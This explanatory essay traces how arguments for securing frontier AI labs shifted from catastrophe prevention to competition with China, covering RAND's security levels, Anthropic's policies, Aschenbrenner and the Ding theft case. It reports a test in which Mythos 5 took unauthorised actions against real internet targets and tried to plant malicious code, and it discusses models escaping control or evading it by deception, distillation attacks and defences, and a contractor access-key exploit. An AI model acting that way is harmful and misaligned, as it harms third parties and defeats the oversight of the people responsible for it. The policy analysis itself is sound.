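# How the case for securing AI labs moved from preventing catastrophe to competing with China, 2023 to 2026

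## What does it mean to secure an AI lab, and why do people say it should be done?

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds AI models that are among the most capable of the day. The two that come up most often, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both American. Securing such a lab means stopping criminals, foreign spies and the lab's own staff from copying what makes its models work. Much of this is ordinary corporate cybersecurity, except that a company can reset stolen passwords but can't get back a stolen copy of its best model.

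Since 2023, companies, think tanks and US officials have repeatedly proposed ways to protect AI labs, and they have mostly given two public reasons. The *catastrophe argument* is that a stolen or uncontrolled model could cause mass harm, whoever holds it. The *competition argument* is that theft would erase the United States' lead over China, which is the gap, usually counted in months, between the best US and Chinese models. Between 2023 and 2026, the emphasis in public documents shifted from catastrophe towards competition, though unevenly. People were already citing national security in 2023, and some still make the catastrophe argument.

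### What a thief could take

The most obvious thing to steal from an AI lab is its *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model. The research organisation RAND (2024), whose report on protecting weights gave the field much of its vocabulary, compared the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. Training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had cost a reported $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). Someone who steals the weights avoids nearly all of the training cost. The thief would need only chips to run the model on and the model's architecture, the layout the numbers fit into, which RAND thought an expert might infer from the weights.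 RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had already leaked beyond recovery.

Size works in the defender's favour. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and a company can notice or throttle a transfer that large.

*Algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how that researchers use to build better models, take up little space and are kept in code, documents and people's heads. RAND left them out of its study partly because a model's architecture is a small piece of information that someone can take out over a network or in their memory, and many more people need to know it than need to read the weights. A rival who obtains insights still needs chips, data and money to train a model, but can apply the insights to every later model too.

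*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, which can copy abilities without a break-in or access to the weights. The copier can open an account like any other customer, and US labs have accused Chinese rivals, including DeepSeek, of doing so. The line between ordinary use and an attack depends on the definition. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary, reports that Anthropic calls a distillation attack successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copy then gets measurably better at high-risk tasks in coding, cyber-offence or biology. As one defence, Anthropic has a small model paraphrase the running commentary that its large model writes between steps, so that a copier gets a less detailed version of the reasoning. Anthropic tested its defences by training models on real transcripts. The copier's gain fell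 clearly in coding and cyber-offence, but the results in biology were mixed, and the company calls the protection "not yet highly robust" against deliberate evasion.

News stories often confuse misusing a model with stealing one. A lab can cut off someone who is misusing its model, but not someone who has copied the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic discovered in April 2026 that a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a working access key. The key let them use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. The contractors took no weights, and Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out.

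### RAND's five levels

To assess how hard the weights are to steal, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier labs and national-security officials. They listed 38 ways to obtain the weights, from password guessing to bribery to military takeover. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a *security level* (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers a system at this level should stop | One of RAND's measures |
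|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Several people must approve sensitive access to the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
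| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights sit on a completely isolated network |

Higher security levels require different kinds of measures. Any company can buy multifactor login off the shelf. Joint approval at SL3 takes staff time, and it makes sense only if the company assumes that one of its own people may be the thief. Isolation at SL5 conflicts with the business, because a lab sells access to its models over the internet. RAND therefore made an exception for the copies of the model that serve customers and called for new hardware to protect them. It judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that labs would probably need help from the national-security agencies to reach it.

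RAND assigned each security measure to the lowest level at which the expected attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably beyond amateurs, professionals and crime syndicates but within reach of states. A lab that prepares only for criminals can meet its own standard without defending against any of the eight.

The scale summarizes expert opinion, and the experts agreed less about its higher levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On the top two levels, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop anyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. RAND also said explicitly that the levels do not determine how much security a lab should have.

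### Where the leading labs stood in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic remained highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council staff member who has examined both labs' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anthropic disputed this, saying that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report.

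The exact rating is therefore uncertain. The broader claim that neither lab could reliably keep out a capable state is better supported, because Anthropic had already conceded this about itself. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its current protections, called ASL-3 (for AI Safety Level), were aimed at cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met the higher standard of protecting against those attackers.

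Despite their similar names, Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards. Anthropic described the security half of ASL-3 as protection against "non-state threat actors", with measures including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval. Until May 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's safety policy excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic then widened the exclusion to cover sophisticated insiders of any kind and all insiders whom a state had compromised. SL3 is meant to cover insider threats, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

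Anthropic's August report listed ten security controls and blacked out the caveats on six of them, so outsiders can't easily judge how well they work. The company expected security to get harder for three reasons. It was adding computing sites run by different providers, some with weaker security than others, and attackers were gaining skill faster than defenders. Stealing model weights would also become comparatively more attractive as labs checked customers more strictly and made distillation harder.

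### The commercial motive and the two public arguments

The oldest reason to guard a model is commercial. A model is expensive to make, and a rival who copies it gets the product without the expense. The company bears that loss itself, so it can decide how much to spend on security, as it would with any trade secret, and the commercial motive alone gives a government little reason to step in. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, said Anthropic cared much more about keeping a powerful technology from spreading to the wrong people than about the commercial loss.

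That concern is the seed of the catastrophe argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Frontier models have, or will soon have, abilities that could help someone kill large numbers of people or cripple essential services.
2. Much of a developer's protection against misuse surrounds the model, and a thief leaves it behind.
3. Some of the people able to steal the weights would use them for harm, pass them to others who would, or lose control of the model.
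4. Nobody can recall a copy.
5. So labs need strong protection before such models exist, and the thief's nationality is beside the point.

The second step has good support. Anthropic sells one model, Fable 5, to the public and restricts another, Mythos 5, to invited users, but the two have identical weights. The difference is that a wider set of filters screens Fable's traffic, so a thief who copied Fable's weights would also have Mythos.

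The first step is more open to dispute. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of labs' internal models, warns that malicious actors who got hold of sufficiently capable models could speed up cyberattacks or cause new pandemics. The evidence so far is of incidents far short of mass harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, and in ten runs a model took unauthorised action against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5, running without its usual safeguards, took most of these actions, and in the worst case it tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. The results give some idea of what a stolen model can do without safeguards.

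Another objection is that the catastrophe argument has force only while the stolen model is well ahead of the free ones. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights for anyone to download, and RAND noted that guarding particular copies of such a model is pointless. According to the commentary on Anthropic's report, GLM 5.3, a freely available Chinese model, was already as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, a gang would gain little by stealing Mythos 5.

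The competition argument starts from a different place:

1. US labs are ahead of Chinese labs.
2. The country that leads in AI will gain lasting economic and military power.
3. Stolen weights, insights or outputs would let Chinese developers skip the work that keeps them behind.
4. The Chinese state has the will and the skill to steal them.
5. So US labs must be able to withstand Chinese state hackers.

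An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, makes the second step of the argument by calling AI research the technology that will define "the next century of global power". For the fourth step, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that China-related hacking activity rose 150% in 2024, and points to breaches at Microsoft and the US State Department. This is good evidence that the hackers are skilled, but weaker evidence that anyone has stolen from an AI lab. The War on the Rocks article says only that Chinese intelligence is "very likely" targeting the labs. The lack of a public case does not prove much either way, since many of RAND's national-security interviewees said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

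The third step is the hardest to assess. Stolen weights lose value to a rival each time the lab they came from finishes a better model. Insights stay useful longer, but only to a developer with enough chips to use them. How many months a theft would save China depends on which asset the thief takes and what else the buyer already has, so showing that theft is possible isn't enough to show that it would wipe out the lead.

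### One theft, judged twice

Suppose a criminal gang steals the weights of a model like Mythos 5, uses the model to attack hospitals for ransom, and sells copies to anyone who pays. If the aim of securing labs is to prevent catastrophe, this is close to the worst outcome, because people who want to do damage now have an unfiltered model and more buyers get it every week. The theft matters much less if the aim is to compete with China, because the gang will never train a rival model and US companies keep their lead unless one of the buyers is a Chinese developer.

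Suppose a careful Chinese state lab got the same file instead. Its staff would keep it on isolated machines, let few people near it and study it to speed up their own next model. Under the competition argument, this would be the disaster to prevent, because months of American work would be lost. Under the catastrophe argument, it would be bad but much less so, because the lab is disciplined, although the dangerous model could now leak from one more place.

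How much security a lab needs also depends on who might steal from it. RAND puts crime syndicates in its third class of attacker, so someone worried only about them might be nearly satisfied with the labs' security as of December 2026. Someone worried about Beijing, or about a hostile government itself using a stolen model to build weapons, could not be.

Few real documents keep the two arguments so far apart, and a phrase such as "national security" fits either one. Five questions help to tell which argument a document depends on:

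- **What harm does it fear?** A pandemic and a lost lead are different harms, even when both appear under the word "risk".
- **Which thief does it name?** It may be anyone at all, or criminals, or states in general, or China alone.
- **Which asset does it guard?** Weights matter to both arguments, while insights and distillation matter more to competition.
- **Who loses if the theft succeeds?** It could be the company, the United States or people everywhere.
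- **What remedy does it ask for?** Some authors want rules that bind the labs, and others want the government to help them.

The Financial Times story described fears that Chinese and other state hackers would steal model weights and that the weights would be put to catastrophic misuse. It was less clear who would be harmed. Two days earlier, the US National Security Agency had warned that undisclosed discoveries at AI companies threatened the encryption that protects much of the world's data, so a theft could hurt people far outside the industry. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports two remedies proposed by former officials. Anne Neuberger, once a US deputy national security adviser, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wanted the government to give them classified threat assessments and specialist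 expertise. Readers who fear a pandemic and readers who fear losing to China could support either remedy.

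## How did the proposals of 2023 and early 2024 justify securing labs?

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had voluntarily promised, among other things, to protect the weights of their unreleased models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) said companies should guard against hackers and insiders "to prevent misuse, reduce risks to society, and protect national security". It mentioned no foreign rival. The companies also promised to test whether their models made biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy themselves. Those tests suggest what kinds of misuse officials had in mind.

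The companies promised modest measures. They would treat the weights as "core intellectual property", give access only to staff whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect insider threats and keep the weights somewhere secure. Although the aim was public safety, each company had only to protect the weights as well as it protected its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that was careless with its secrets could be just as careless with its weights and still keep the promise. The promise covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which left out GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. In September the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), another round of pledges, used the same words about weights. Senator Richard Blumenthal praised the July promises at a hearing four days after they were announced but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", according to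 *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a record of the hearing in Tech Policy Press.

### What Anthropic meant by "national security"

Anthropic published its own proposal, *Frontier Model Security* (2023), on the day of that hearing. The company argued that future models could "upend economic and national security affairs within and among nation-states", and that labs therefore had to protect them from "theft or misuse" far better than other companies protect commercial technology. Anthropic named no country and described potential thieves only as "highly resourced malicious cyber actors". Someone worried about China could still have agreed with the whole post, since any state would like to be first with a technology that upsets relations between states.

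A day later, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) described the danger more specifically. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful information out of the company's model, using a version without the monitoring applied to the public one. In some areas the model gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology faster than internet access alone would. It thought the effect was probably small in 2023 but expected a real danger within two to three years, and it called this a risk to national security. Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive, so the public had to take the finding largely on trust.

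Anthropic's main security recommendation was *two-party control*, under which nobody would have standing access to the most sensitive systems used to build and run frontier models. An engineer who needed access would ask a colleague, give a business reason and get it for a limited time. Anthropic also wanted labs to follow two existing standards for secure software, which together let people trace a model in use back to the company that built it. The government could require these practices in federal contracts with AI companies and the cloud providers that host them. Because many labs rented their computers from those providers, a purchasing rule would work much like a regulation and could take effect sooner. Anthropic proposed treating AI labs like banks, as a critical industry that shares information about threats with government agencies. It thought voluntary arrangements could come first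 and legal requirements later.

### One policy for theft and for escape

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about what the company must do before training or releasing more dangerous models. It has since rewritten the policy several times. The policy's rationale is preventing catastrophe, which Anthropic defined as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

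The company separated the risks of using a model from those that "arise from merely possessing" one, which it called *containment risks*. A thief might use a stolen model to make weapons of mass destruction, or a model might escape on its own during internal use. Strong security was the main protection against both. A model's escape would not give a foreign rival anything, so someone who cared only about the lead over China would have had little reason to include that risk.

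Anthropic's security requirements rose with a model's abilities. It placed the models of 2023 at ASL-2, judging that merely possessing them posed no significant risk of catastrophe, and promised only to keep out opportunistic attackers. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tests of its ability to act and spread on its own. Security then had to be strong enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the model and states could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model neared ASL-3 before that security was ready.

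Anthropic's test for dangerous models accounted for the possibility of theft. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can undo it cheaply. The company therefore judged a model by what it could do after extra training that cost less than 1% of the original training cost, even if the finished product reliably refused. It also held that its own models would need protection even if other companies' language models were as dangerous. That rule guards against a race to the bottom, but it does not answer the objection about free models.

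In announcing the policy, Anthropic (2023) named "terrorists or state actors" who might use a model to create bioweapons. One passage in the policy itself comes close to the competition argument. Guessing at what ASL-4 might mean, the company suggested a model whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". As in the competition argument, the thief is another developer who uses the stolen model to build better ones, but Anthropic worried that this developer would then build something capable of catastrophe. It thought that theft of an ASL-4 model should be prohibitively expensive for a state, even with help from many employees and the model itself. Meeting that standard would probably take new research and years of planning.

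### A duty to report

On October 30, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Trump later revoked. The order directed the Commerce Department to make companies report who owned and held the weights of their most powerful models, and what "physical and cybersecurity measures" protected them.

The reason for the rule can be found in its definition of the models it covered. A *dual-use foundation model* was one that did well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had fitted safeguards for users, which makes sense if part of the fear is that someone will get hold of the model without those safeguards.

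Until the department set its own criteria, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold reflects fear of engineered disease rather than competition with China.

The order required companies to describe their security but set no minimum standard, so a company could admit to poor protection and still comply. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. He also told the department to draft rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented computers to train large models that could help in cyberattacks. But he promised to promote AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

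### RAND, its critics and Gladstone AI

RAND researchers published an interim report on protecting model weights in October 2023 and the final version, which set out five security levels, in May 2024. They began the final report with the misuse of AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They cited the Bletchley Declaration, which China and other governments had signed at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. They observed that risks of national importance would add "the security and interests of the broader public" to the commercial motive for protecting weights.

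In discussing attackers, the researchers cited China for the size of its hacking force, which the head of the FBI had implied numbered more than 175,000. They also cited an estimate that North Korea's cyber budget was $400 million to $800 million, and a press report that US spy agencies had run 231 cyber operations in 2011. These figures help a lab's defenders judge how strong an attacker might be, but they don't show what China would gain from a stolen model.

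Sella Nevo, the lead author, was plainer with the press, telling VentureBeat in late 2023 that models could plausibly have "significant national security importance" within two years. The reporter gave the development of biological weapons as an example. That fit Nevo's job as director of RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies.

RAND and Anthropic did not work independently. Anthropic drew its ASL-3 security measures from the RAND study before it came out and credited the researchers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited Senate testimony by RAND's chief, Jason Matheny, who co-wrote the interim report. RAND in turn thanked Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, and Anne Neuberger, then a White House official, among the experts it had consulted. The similar reasons RAND and Anthropic give are therefore weaker evidence of a broad consensus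 than they appear.

Others disputed the reasoning at the time. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton argued in a policy brief that openly available weights should be judged by the extra risk they posed compared with closed models or older technology, and that evidence of any extra risk was "quite limited". William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was too late to worry about leaks because capable models were already free to download. Clinton and Nevo partly agreed. Clinton said the open models of the day did not pose the biggest risks, and Nevo was not worried about the models then available. Both based their case on a forecast about future models.

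Gladstone AI, a small American company that the State Department had commissioned to study the dangers of advanced AI, proposed the harshest measures. Its March 2024 plan, *Defense in Depth*, grouped those dangers into the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of human control over it. Gladstone wanted Congress to ban the training of models above a set amount of computing power and to create an agency to license those below it. It also suggested that the government consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. It called for tighter controls on exports of AI chips, a policy usually aimed at China, but justified them by the same two dangers. The plan carried a notice that it did not represent the government's views.

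### Which thief, and what would be stolen

The White House, Anthropic and RAND differed more over who might steal from the labs and what the labs should protect than over the harm they feared.

| Document | Possible thief | What to guard | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Hackers and insiders, without further detail | Unreleased weights | The company, society and the nation |
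| Anthropic, July 2023 | Well-resourced hackers | Weights and the research behind them | Nations, none of them named |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Criminals, terrorists and industrial spies first, then states | Weights, code and training techniques | Anyone a catastrophe might reach |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | "Sophisticated threats" to the training process | Weights and the training process | US security, economy and public health |
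| RAND, May 2024 | Anyone from amateurs to the most capable states | Weights only | The company and the wider public |

Anthropic expected AI to raise the danger from non-state attackers first, and left protection against states mostly to later levels. That order follows from the catastrophe argument, whereas someone who mainly feared losing the lead to China would have put protection against states first.

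The proposals already sought to protect assets that are important to the competition argument. Anthropic promised to limit access to its training techniques because spreading them could spread dangerous models and empower "bad actors". RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later covered the same subject but put the erosion of technological leads first and dangerous capabilities second. Anthropic's 2023 policy also described distillation as a form of abuse that labs should monitor for at ASL-2, without mentioning Chinese companies.

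### China before 2024

Washington was already competing with China over AI. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade and urged the country to stay two generations ahead in chipmaking. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, citing military uses and human-rights abuses. These measures mostly concerned hardware, and the restrictions did not protect the model weights on American labs' servers.

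Other warnings about China concerned repression. In June 2023, Cain told a Senate subcommittee that China had used AI to build the world's most sophisticated surveillance state, with help from American business leaders (Cain 2023, *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China's AI Totalitarianism*). He wanted to defend democracy and human rights.

Amodei connected the rivalry with China to lab security at the July 2023 hearing. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), his first recommendation was that the United States secure its AI supply chain "in order to maintain its lead" and to keep the technology from bad actors. He included in that chain chipmaking machines, chips, and the trained models on the servers of companies like his, and he said the models were vulnerable to "export" through cybertheft. By treating theft as a kind of export, Amodei applied the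 reasoning behind export controls on chips to model weights. He asked for strict, mandatory cybersecurity standards for companies.

He referred to America's lead three times and warned against handing AI's power to "adversaries who do not share our values", though he named none. Most of his argument was about misuse. He told senators that within two to three years AI might supply all the missing steps in a large-scale biological attack, and that bad actors could build such a system, steal one or adapt an open one. That period ended in July 2026. The lack of a mass-casualty attack since then doesn't show that he was wrong, because he forecast an ability and not an attack.

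Amodei wanted America to lead in AI partly so that it could be careful. He argued that a secure supply chain would give the country "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" without losing its lead. He said those standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary.

Senator Josh Hawley pressed the China question, asking Amodei whether the United States should restrict components made in China. Amodei replied that he knew little about that and was more worried about models ending up in the wrong places, and he spoke of theft by "some state actor or criminal or rogue organization". Hawley then raised a possible invasion of Taiwan, where factories make many of the most advanced chips, and called for strategic decoupling from China. Blumenthal later asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI.

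Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had visited China the month before, answered that Americans had "slightly overstated the level of threat". He said Chinese developers had mostly copied American systems, and the copies were not nearly as good. Russell took this as a sign of weakness, though three years later it might sound like a reason to worry about theft. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer, wanted the United States to agree on safety rules with China. Bloomberg chose the more frightening subject for its headline, *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023).

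Most of these documents do not mention China, but that is weak evidence of what their writers privately feared. Some may have had China in mind when they wrote "states" or "adversaries", and the Biden administration had a diplomatic reason to avoid naming China, since it wanted to discuss AI safety with Beijing. The omission is better evidence of which reason for securing labs the writers expected to persuade the public.

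The national-security case for securing labs in 2023 and early 2024 combined fear of catastrophe with competition with China, but it rested mainly on misuse and loss of control. If China had had no AI industry, Amodei would have had to rewrite his supply-chain recommendation, but the White House promises, Anthropic's scaling policy and the reporting rule could have stayed almost unchanged. Without the fear of AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and models escaping human control, Anthropic would have had no reason to write its scaling policy, and Biden's reporting rule would have lost all three of its examples. Amodei valued the lead over China largely because it would allow more time to make AI safe.

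## When did competition with China become a leading argument?

Competition with China became a leading argument for securing AI labs in 2024, President Biden's last full year in office. In the 2023 proposals, Amodei was unusual in emphasizing America's lead, which he valued mostly for the extra time it would give. By the end of 2024, a former OpenAI researcher, the head of OpenAI, the White House and a commission that advises Congress had all made the lead a prominent argument for guarding American AI or building it faster. Most still feared mass harm but usually mentioned it second.

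### Aschenbrenner's two assets

The former researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for securing AI labs to compete with China in June 2024, in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as people at every mental task, by about 2027. He expected the superintelligence that followed to decide military competition between countries, and argued that America's investment would count for nothing if China could steal the result. As things stood, he wrote, "the leading Chinese AGI labs won't be in Beijing or Shanghai" but in San Francisco and London.

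He wanted to protect model weights and what he called algorithmic secrets, and he thought they would become urgent at different times. Weights did not matter much yet, because GPT-4's would do little for China without the methods that produced them. They would matter enormously once a model could do AI research by itself. In the scenario that worried him most, China steals such a model just as American labs start using it to design its successors. China runs thousands of copies to do AI research and closes the gap at once, even if it had been far behind. Both countries then race, and neither has time for safety precautions. Guarding weights against a state would take years of work on new hardware and new kinds of data centre, so he wanted the effort to begin immediately.

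The secrets needed protection sooner, because labs were already inventing the methods that AGI would depend on. Aschenbrenner claimed that stealing them would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He reasoned that better methods were cutting the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, which compounds to roughly tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their methods to themselves, so he put the advantage at 10 to 100 times. He also estimated that US export controls on chips had raised Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold, so on his figures one year's worth of leaked methods would cancel out the controls' effect.

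He also thought that labs would soon run out of text to train on, and that simply building bigger models would then stop working. He expected whoever found the next method to move ahead, and China to be stuck without it.

The tenfold figure depends on how long Chinese labs would take to find the same methods independently. If they needed only a year, the gain from theft would be threefold. Aschenbrenner expected the gap to widen because leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, an assumption that DeepSeek's success would soon test. He also forecast that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, which is hard to check because competent spies keep their thefts secret.

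Aschenbrenner's historical example has the same weakness. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly and had no published result to check against, and the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner calls a decisive wrong path. Secrecy worked there because the Germans had made a mistake, and a rival who measured correctly would not have needed Fermi's figures.

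### What he wanted labs to do

Aschenbrenner thought labs could at first do a good deal on their own to protect their secrets. Thousands of people had access to important secrets, he said, though probably only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. Labs could vet those people, keep them apart and watch them closely. He gave the example of quantitative trading firms, which already kept secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

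He expected China to spend billions of dollars on theft once its leaders understood what AGI meant, and for that he wanted much harsher measures:

- data centres with no connection to outside networks, guarded like the most secure military bases
- research staff working only in rooms built for handling classified information
- security clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave
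- approval from several people before anyone runs any code
- encryption built into the hardware, and close checks on everyone who supplies it
- repeated attempts by the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body to break in.

He called RAND's report the best public guide to such measures but rejected its exception for the machines that run a model for customers. He wanted the same intense security for those machines because he expected labs to run automated researchers on them. He did not explain how a company would sell access to a model behind such defences.

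In his view, only the government could vet staff this thoroughly or threaten people with prison for leaking. An unnamed security expert had estimated that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made that its top priority. The expert thought that getting the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project. This estimate is one person's guess, but it fits RAND's judgement that labs would probably need help from the national-security agencies to reach SL5.

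Aschenbrenner also cited the rivalry with China in answering the objection that security slows research. He argued that a lab accepting a 10% slowdown alone would fall behind its American competitors, so no lab had much reason to go first. The country would still be better off if every lab accepted the slowdown, because keeping slightly slower progress in America is better than having China immediately copy everything developed at full speed.

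He discussed catastrophe only after making the case about China. "Even besides national competition", he wrote, labs had to guard their weights because a terrorist or rogue state could steal a model and remove its safeguards, and because good security would help contain an AI that escaped human control. He also argued that a lead of a year or two would leave time to make superintelligence safe.

The chapter gives both reasons for securing labs, but competition with China shaped its priorities. It puts protecting secret training methods first, a defense mainly against a rival developer, because terrorists could do little with an unpublished method. Anthropic's 2023 policy also protected training techniques, but it prepared for criminals and terrorists before states.

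### How good was the evidence of theft?

Aschenbrenner relied heavily on general evidence of what spies can do, such as hacking any iPhone from its phone number. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that China was downloading American labs' research every night.

Gladstone AI's founders, whose March plan had relied on the catastrophe argument, made a similar claim the same month. Jeremie and Edouard Harris told The Washington Times (2024) that, according to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs, staff took their laptops to Starbucks and some ran experiments on models without proper supervision. Edouard Harris dismissed the worry that better security would let China catch up. He said America had no lead to protect because what it was developing was "just being stolen on a routine basis".

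The Harris brothers did not identify a stolen file, a thief or the lab concerned, and withheld details to protect their sources. They described a security official at one lab who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. The Harrises were right that the lack of resemblance proved nothing, but it was not evidence of theft either. Google DeepMind had at least taken the risk seriously. In 2023 it told members of the House of Representatives that it was rethinking what it published because of how China might use it.

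The best public evidence was the case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google whom prosecutors charged in March 2024. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began taking files in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. According to the indictment, which Aschenbrenner quoted, he pasted Google's material into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. He took thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train large models, and Google did not notice at the time. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* (2026), he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, in 2023 and applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

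Prosecutors expanded the charges in February 2025, and in January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

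Chhabria let the trade-secret convictions stand. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, though each count carried a maximum of ten years, and ordered him to pay about $190,000 in restitution. Ding appealed. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

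The case is good evidence that one employee could take the know-how behind a leading company's AI and that he saw a business for it in China, but it is poor evidence that Beijing was directing thefts from AI labs. RAND expected a company at SL3 to stop this kind of thief, and SL3 falls well short of the measures Aschenbrenner wanted. Google would have needed to notice the copying and pasting to stop it, but would not have needed an isolated data centre.

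### From an essay to government policy

In July 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in a Washington Post op-ed that control of AI's future would go either to a coalition led by the United States or to authoritarian governments that would use AI to entrench their power. His first proposal for keeping the coalition ahead was better cyberdefence and data-centre security, to stop hackers from stealing model weights and training data. OpenAI stood to gain from government support for American AI, so the op-ed is better evidence of what Altman expected to persuade Washington than of how great the danger was.

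Biden's officials made the same connection in October, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Biden had called for the memorandum in his 2023 executive order. The reporting rule in that order was based on the fear of mass harm, but in the memorandum he promised to protect American AI from foreign spies "to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities".

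The memorandum also widened the list of things to protect. Officials coined the term *critical technical artifacts* for information that would greatly lower the cost of "recreating, attaining, or using" a model's abilities. The term covers weights and, in some cases, training data and code. The definition depends on how much a thief would save rather than how much damage the thief could do. Biden also told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques or algorithmic improvements. Aschenbrenner's "secrets" were similar kinds of knowledge.

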